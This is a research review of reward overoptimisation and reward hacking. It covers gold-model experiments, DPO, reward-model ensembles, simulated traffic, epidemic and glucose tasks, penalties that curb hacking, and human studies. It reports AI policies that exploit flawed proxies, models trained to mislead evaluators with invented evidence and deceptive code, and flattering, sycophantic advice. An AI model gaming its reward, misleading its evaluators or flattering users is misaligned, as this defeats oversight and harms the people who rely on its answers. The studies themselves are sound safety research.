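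They also tested the KL penalty that developers commonly add during reinforcement learning. For any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

A weak penalty is still risky if training runs to the end. The optimal policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a proxy scores a bad answer 0.5 too high, that answer becomes about 150 times too likely compared with correctly scored ones when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times too likely when λ is 0.05. This is why *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* finds that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with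 the size of its errors and with the inverse of the penalty weight.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, relative to the base policy. One might hope this prevents overoptimisation, since there is no separate score to exploit.

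Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven settings of how far the policy could move from the base policy. Their reference measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the base policy increased. With looser limits, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

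The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, like the formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the general rise and fall more than it supports a particular formula.

The decline happens because comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which a person preferred the first answer to the second and one with the opposite preference. The training loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely, whether each has a probability of one half or close to zero. If both are close to zero, the policy almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small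 network on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Larger models did better here. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately and relied more on answer length, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result alongside the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiments and simulations in which more capable agents got lower true reward. The first two results can be reconciled because the policy in DPO also serves as an implicit reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy too, and larger proxies had already reduced overoptimisation when the two were separate.

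### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, several of them together should be harder for a policy to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs they also flipped a random 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

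They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four proxies score an answer at 0.5 and a faulty one scores it at 3. Its mean is 1.0, which is higher than the mean of a better answer that all five score at 0.8. Its lowest score is 0.5. Its variance is 1, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the third method also gives it 0.5. The better answer gets 0.8 under both of the last two methods, so both choose it.

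For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, with or without label noise. Taking the mean did not prevent it when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30 percent higher than with single proxies when labels were clean, and as much as 75 percent higher when they were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) reports similar gold scores from a design that needs less compute because three scoring layers share one network.

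Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preference data from people. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

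This diversity made ensembles more useful. An ensemble of the largest reward models from different pretraining runs chose a summary that beat the base policy's summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3 percent for an average single model. An ensemble that shares a pretraining run, the kind Coste and colleagues used, takes less compute to train but therefore captures only part of the benefit.

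Even in the diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All five reward models favoured these changes, so neither their average nor their lowest score exposed the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction when outputs are far from the training data.

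*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a proof that fits both sets of results. If the errors of the reward models average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the gold reward. If the reward models share an error, adding more of them does not remove it. An experiment with a gold model is likely to make ensembles look better than they are, because random seeds and random label noise produce errors that average out.

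### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Another remedy is to stop periodically, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If α and β stay the same and the distance d is divided equally into k rounds, the final gold score increases by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

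In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, though the gains became small after the third and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive when training restarted from the base policy in each round.

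Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Using only the newest comparisons still helped a lot, so part of the benefit came from comparing the current policy's answers.

The starting point of each round also mattered. The prediction assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. When Wolf and colleagues did this, policies that had overoptimised in an early round failed to recover, and their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model can therefore correct the proxy without repairing a policy that the old one damaged. Restarting the policy each round was more reliable, although it discards what the policy had learned.

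### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

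In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and provide no information about any other answer. Even someone who knew which of the 2pM was best could gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The KL limit separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower of the two caps applies.

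To show that a policy can come close to this limit, they take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. The best relevant answer gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). When M is large, log √M is about half of log M, so this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same rate holds with noisy labels, but the guaranteed gain then depends on the amount of noise.

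The budget K should therefore be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With a hundred times as much data, the budget should increase by only about 4.6 nats.

The formula also implies that data has sharply diminishing returns. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to roughly its fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double the gain. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by about 40 percent.

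Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained ten versions of a proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to select among as many as 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. For each version, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of samples. They then repeated the analysis, reweighting the answers by proxy score to approximate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

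With clean labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold scores (R²). For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, it explained 99.2 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Drawing labels at random according to the size of the gold-score difference changed about a third of them and lowered the R² for √log M to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent.

The evidence for quickly diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula, √log M, is weaker because plain log M fits almost as well. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation with clean labels, and it explained slightly more than √log M did with noisy ones. The square root fit significantly better, however, for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over the tested range, but they lead to very different forecasts.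 If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would require squaring M, which means 360,000 comparisons instead of 130 billion. Both calculations assume that the gain is strictly proportional to log M or √log M, whereas the fitted curves included an added constant.

M does not translate directly into the number of labels a company should buy. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts, and the improvement reflects more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. They also used the gold model to find the best number of samples, which a developer without a gold model could not do. Finally, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

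The theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, as does the information bound of Marklund and colleagues. It also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed. Real reward models generalise, and the gold scores in the experiment were not normally distributed, so it is a little surprising that the formula fits. Generalisation might change the constants more than the shape of the curve, but nobody has shown this. Better methods of choosing which answers to compare could change the shape too.

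### What a gold model leaves out

People are less consistent than a reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, directly tests whether this matters by training policies on labels from paid raters, from a varied pool of 13 simulated raters with added noise, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. As the proxy score increased, win rates rose and then fell for policies trained on labels from the paid raters or the noisy pool, but did not fall for those trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt.

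The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human raters on individual comparisons more often than the pool did, but its labels were much more consistent than people's, with an error of 0.10 against its own majority vote, compared with 0.35 for people. Despite the closer agreement, an experimenter who relied on the prompt would have reached the wrong conclusion about overoptimisation, believing that developers could optimise for much longer. They would also have concluded that choosing the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO, whereas human raters preferred PPO. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw gold scores fall, presumably because their proxies were smaller than the gold model.

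Adding random noise to the labels makes an experiment more realistic, but human raters also have consistent biases, which don't average out as the data grow the way random errors do. For example, both the paid raters and the simulated ones in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers.

An answer can also win approval by misleading the judge. In these experiments, any answer with a high gold score counts as good, even if it scored well by looking better than it is. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work, and mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold-model experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want.

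The riddle about the sponge shows that gold models also make ordinary errors. The gold model scored the answer about potholes 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so by that measure the proxy had improved the answer. When the gold model and the proxy share errors, the measured gap is too small. Shared errors are likely because the two models often have similar origins. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for instance, both used the GPT-3 architecture.

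Eisenstein and colleagues could estimate the effect because they used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons. They found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse when PaLM 2 was the judge. They concluded that a judge trained on the same preference data as the proxies can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

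## Simulations in which the true reward is known

A simulator avoids the errors of a gold reward model because the true reward is exact. Simulated agents also act over many steps, so researchers can see how a policy exploits a proxy as well as how much true reward it loses.

### Nine flawed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy drives a few of the cars on a highway, and a standard model of human driving controls the others. In the epidemic task, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and receives test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it sets the insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a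 river and shoots enemies.

They wrote nine proxies for these tasks, with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes every part of the true reward but gets the parts' relative importance wrong. A proxy with the wrong concept, which they call an "ontological" flaw, uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of travel time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

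| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Wrong concept | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Sudden fall |
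| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Wrong concept | No fall |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Wrong concept | Gradual fall |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of those five cases. It fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept. That fits the theory of omitted attributes, since a misweighted proxy still gives some reward for everything people want. But nine cases are too few to be sure, and a more badly misweighted proxy might have done more harm.

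### What greater capability did

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the policy network's parameter count, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Because a larger network is not always more capable, they also varied capability in three other ways.

In Riverraid, training for more steps on a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight raised both the proxy and the true reward at first, but then the true reward fell. Larger networks had apparently optimised the same proxy without harm, so a proxy can work under one kind of added capability and fail under another. In the traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration, by rounding its choices to smaller steps, left the proxy score roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the policy better information, and again the proxy score hardly changed while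 the true reward fell slightly. A developer who tracked only the proxy would have missed the decline in both of these tasks.

The clearest example is a group of cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy rewards a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

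An invented example shows how stopping a car can raise the average speed but lengthen the average commute. Suppose 19 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, everyone drives at 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 25 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 23.75, even with the stopped car counted as zero. The 19 drivers save 10 seconds each, or 190 seconds in total, so the average commute is worse once the stopped car is more than 190 seconds late. The average commute then grows without limit for as long as the car waits, while the average speed stays at 23.75 because a stopped car counts as zero however long it has been there.

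It is a little surprising that this took a larger network, because stopping is very simple. Perhaps the larger networks were better at discovering during training that stopping increased their reward.

In the epidemic task, policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which benefited health and the economy. The true reward still fell because it included a political penalty for strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

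In Riverraid, greater capability did not reduce the true reward when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which rises when the plane destroys enemies but also when it passes checkpoints. Larger networks steered better, so they survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards. Some policies scored well on the proxy by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran, but larger networks did not generally become more likely to use this harmful strategy.

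These results seem to conflict with the gold-model experiments, where policy size barely mattered. But those experiments covered a narrow range of sizes, and a sudden change of strategy could easily occur outside it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a wider range, with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Under several reward designs and at several sizes, gains in proxy reward came disproportionately from answers that a separate check rejected. When the reward depended only on the format of answers about charts, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

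### Detecting a sudden fall

Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions and argue that extrapolating from smaller systems would miss them. They therefore tested whether a detector could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward. The detector measured how much an unknown policy's choice of actions differed from that of a trusted policy, which people had verified to be acceptable, in the same situations.

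Each detector's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tests. One detector, which averaged the difference over time, scored 89 percent on a highway bottleneck but only 53 percent on the merging cars with the speed proxy. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 71 percent on the same merging test but 57 percent when the proxy had the wrong scope. Each test had only 10 to 23 policies, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results give no reason to think that one simple measure of unusual behaviour would be enough.

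### Defining hacking by a correlation that breaks

To check whether the harmful proxies were bad from the start, Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once when its proxy score was highest. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policy but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Only the speed proxy for merging cars had a negative correlation with the true reward.

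Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

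The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, without requiring the near-perfect agreement that the hackability theorems do. It also has a clear threshold, but the threshold can be lenient. If a policy's true reward rises a long way and then loses most of the gain, the policy has not hacked its reward by this definition as long as its true reward stays above the base policy's, which is easy when the base policy is poor.

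"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" tests its definition of reward hacking on the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters served as the true reward. In all five settings, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the base policy. Optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward well below the base policy's.

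In the merging-traffic simulation, when cars drive as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's behaviour contains hardly any cases in which the two rewards conflict, and optimisation leads the policy into exactly those cases. This also explains why speed correlates positively with the true reward here, although Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. They measured it over whole runs of policies in training, not over moments of humanlike driving.

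### A guarantee for policies that stay close

If hacking requires behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, a penalty on such behaviour should prevent it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² (chi-squared) is a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures (their visit counts for each state and action). To compute it, divide the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

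The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy whose divergence from the base policy is χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

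The proxy can also rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. A policy must achieve more than √(1 − r²) of this maximum to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. That is 60 percent when r is 0.8 and 95 percent when r is 0.3. If χ² and the proxy gain are both 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 when r is 0.8 but only 0.15 when r is 0.3. A weakly correlated proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty and guarantees a smaller true gain.

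The guarantee prevents hacking but does not ensure improvement. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the formula does not guarantee an improvement for any policy. If improvement requires doing something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

This χ² penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty when a policy adopts behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a policy spends half its time on something that the base policy does 1 percent of the time. The KL divergence is then 1.6 nats and χ² is about 24. If the base policy does it only 0.01 percent of the time, the KL divergence rises to 3.9 nats, but χ² rises to about 2,500.

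Second, the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, not how often the policy reaches it. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision looks almost the same action by action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

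### Tests against the usual penalty

ORPO, their training method, estimates the divergence with a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's visits from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
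| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose task, the χ² penalty on visits achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward, whereas the usual penalty achieved none. A KL penalty on visits did almost as well, at −48.9, so most of the advantage came from penalising visits. In the epidemic task, the χ² penalty achieved only 11 percent of the possible improvement. For the chatbot, the two penalties had similar medians, but χ² was more reliable. GPT-4o mini rated the trained chatbot's answers above the base policy's 52 to 54 percent of the time in all five χ² runs, while one run with the KL penalty fell to 12 percent.

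Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the traffic task, halving the weight on visits from 0.00002 to 0.00001 lowered the median true reward from −1.35 thousand to −54.35 thousand. Even at 0.00002, results varied widely between runs.

### Preparing for every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* replaces the lower bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, which is a gain of

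r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain in standard deviations. Training maximises this quantity. The term G² appears because some of the policy's change is needed to raise the proxy, and only the rest of the change can work against the true reward. If r is 0.8 and both G and χ² are 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the earlier formula. If χ² is 4, the two formulas give −0.24 and −0.25. The improvement is therefore substantial only for policies that change little beyond what raising the proxy requires.

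In the traffic task, the worst case improved from about −19,600 standard deviations with ORPO to −268. ORPO's figure was so low partly because its second network had too little training and failed to penalise some behaviour that the reference policy never showed. But −268 is still very bad, and the worst case was also negative in the epidemic, glucose and chatbot tasks, at −63, −1.7 and −0.1. Each of these four policies would do worse than the reference policy under some true reward with the assumed correlation.

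The worst case became positive in the traffic and epidemic tasks when a variant of the method assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It became slightly negative again when the evaluation used the true reward's actual features, some of which the policy had not trained on. Knowing what people might care about seems to matter more here than the choice of formula.

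Results on the true reward were more mixed. In the epidemic task, the robust policy scored −11.0, better than ORPO's −12.8 and the reference policy's −12.0. In the traffic task, it scored −750, worse than ORPO's −666, though both beat the reference policy's −1,004. Protecting against other possible true rewards normally means giving up some performance on the actual one.

Training also requires a value for r, and the paper acknowledges there is no principled way to choose one. Of nine values tried in the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy that beat the reference policy. Developers could estimate r by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour on the true reward, but this again requires a reliable way to measure what people want.

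### What the experimenter decides

An experimenter who writes both rewards also chooses which one counts as true. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient with little money, so the true reward was the expected cost of treatment and the proxy was a measure of health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, so the true reward fell. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy, so spending more on insulin to reduce the patient's risk counts as a success in their study but a failure in Pan and colleagues' study.

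The experimenter also partly chooses the size of the gap. In the epidemic task, doubling the weight on political cost would double the true reward that a policy ignoring it loses to that cost. Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies themselves, so the fact that five were harmful doesn't indicate how often engineers' proxies fail. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. This is sensible when testing a remedy, but it means that their results can't show how common hacking is. Their chatbot task also lacked a known true reward in the sense that the other tasks had one. They left that entry in the table blank because they found that a policy could hack the larger reward model too.

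Simulators are better suited to comparing remedies on the same flawed proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses several of the same tasks to test a method that corrects the proxy instead of restraining the policy. The method learns a correction to add to the proxy from comparisons between the behaviour of the proxy-trained policy and that of a reference policy. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour and leave the better one's score unchanged. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, those comparisons were simulated by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the known true reward. Apart from random noise, they fully reflect every second that a car spends stuck on the ramp, whereas a person watching two recordings of busy traffic might not notice the car at all.

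## Experiments and surveys on people's judgments of AI output

A reward model can predict its raters' judgments perfectly and still be a poor proxy if the raters approve of answers that don't serve them. Experiments that use another model in place of people can't detect this, so researchers have to check ratings from real people. For some tasks, they can compare the ratings with the correct answer. For others, they look at how an answer affects the person who rated it, or ask that person to rate it again.

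### Convincing answers that are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

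The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models: one fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers, and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

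| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the specialised reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

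The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. After training, the model's arguments were less often self-contradictory and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One evaluator accepted a program that passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's attempt had passed 58 percent of them but failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model gave correct answers more often and its errors misled people far less often.

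Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

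The table is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, and the models are too old and small to represent current ones. However, evaluators with relevant experience, a financial incentive and a few minutes to decide accepted most of the wrong answers in the reading task once a model had been optimised against a flawed reward, so ratings collected under those conditions would not have revealed the flaw.

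*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different reference measure. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The benchmark measured the content of the answers, not whether they led anyone to make a worse decision.

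### Flattering advice

Personal advice can't be graded against a set of correct answers, but researchers can measure how it affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, was in 11 models. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87 percent. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

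They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from that forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

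The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

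A developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings, or by how many users planned to return, would have picked the sycophantic one every time. Participants also trusted it more and often described it as objective or fair. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but neither this nor a neutral tone reduced its effect on their judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

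This is some of the best evidence that ratings can move against people's interests, because the same participants supplied both the rating and the reference measure. It is less certain that willingness to repair a conflict measures their interests. It seems a reasonable measure for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous situations in the live chats, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The scales also record intentions just after a single conversation, not what people did later or whether they were glad of it.

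The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The effects in the table could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise and less fond of the chatbot. An experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, described in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), partly fills this gap. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more, though this is only their own rating. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

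Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures what it calls reward tilt, roughly how much more a reward model favours answers that accept the user's premise, and finds that the tilt predicts which way a policy's behaviour drifts. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time when a user's premise is false. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to these choices scores agreement 0.2 higher. If the base policy agrees with false premises 20 percent of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, and agrees 65 percent of the time. The reward model represents its raters accurately, but the policy still becomes far more agreeable than their slight preference would suggest. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively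 flattering update to its GPT-4o model.

### Raters who disagree, with others and with themselves

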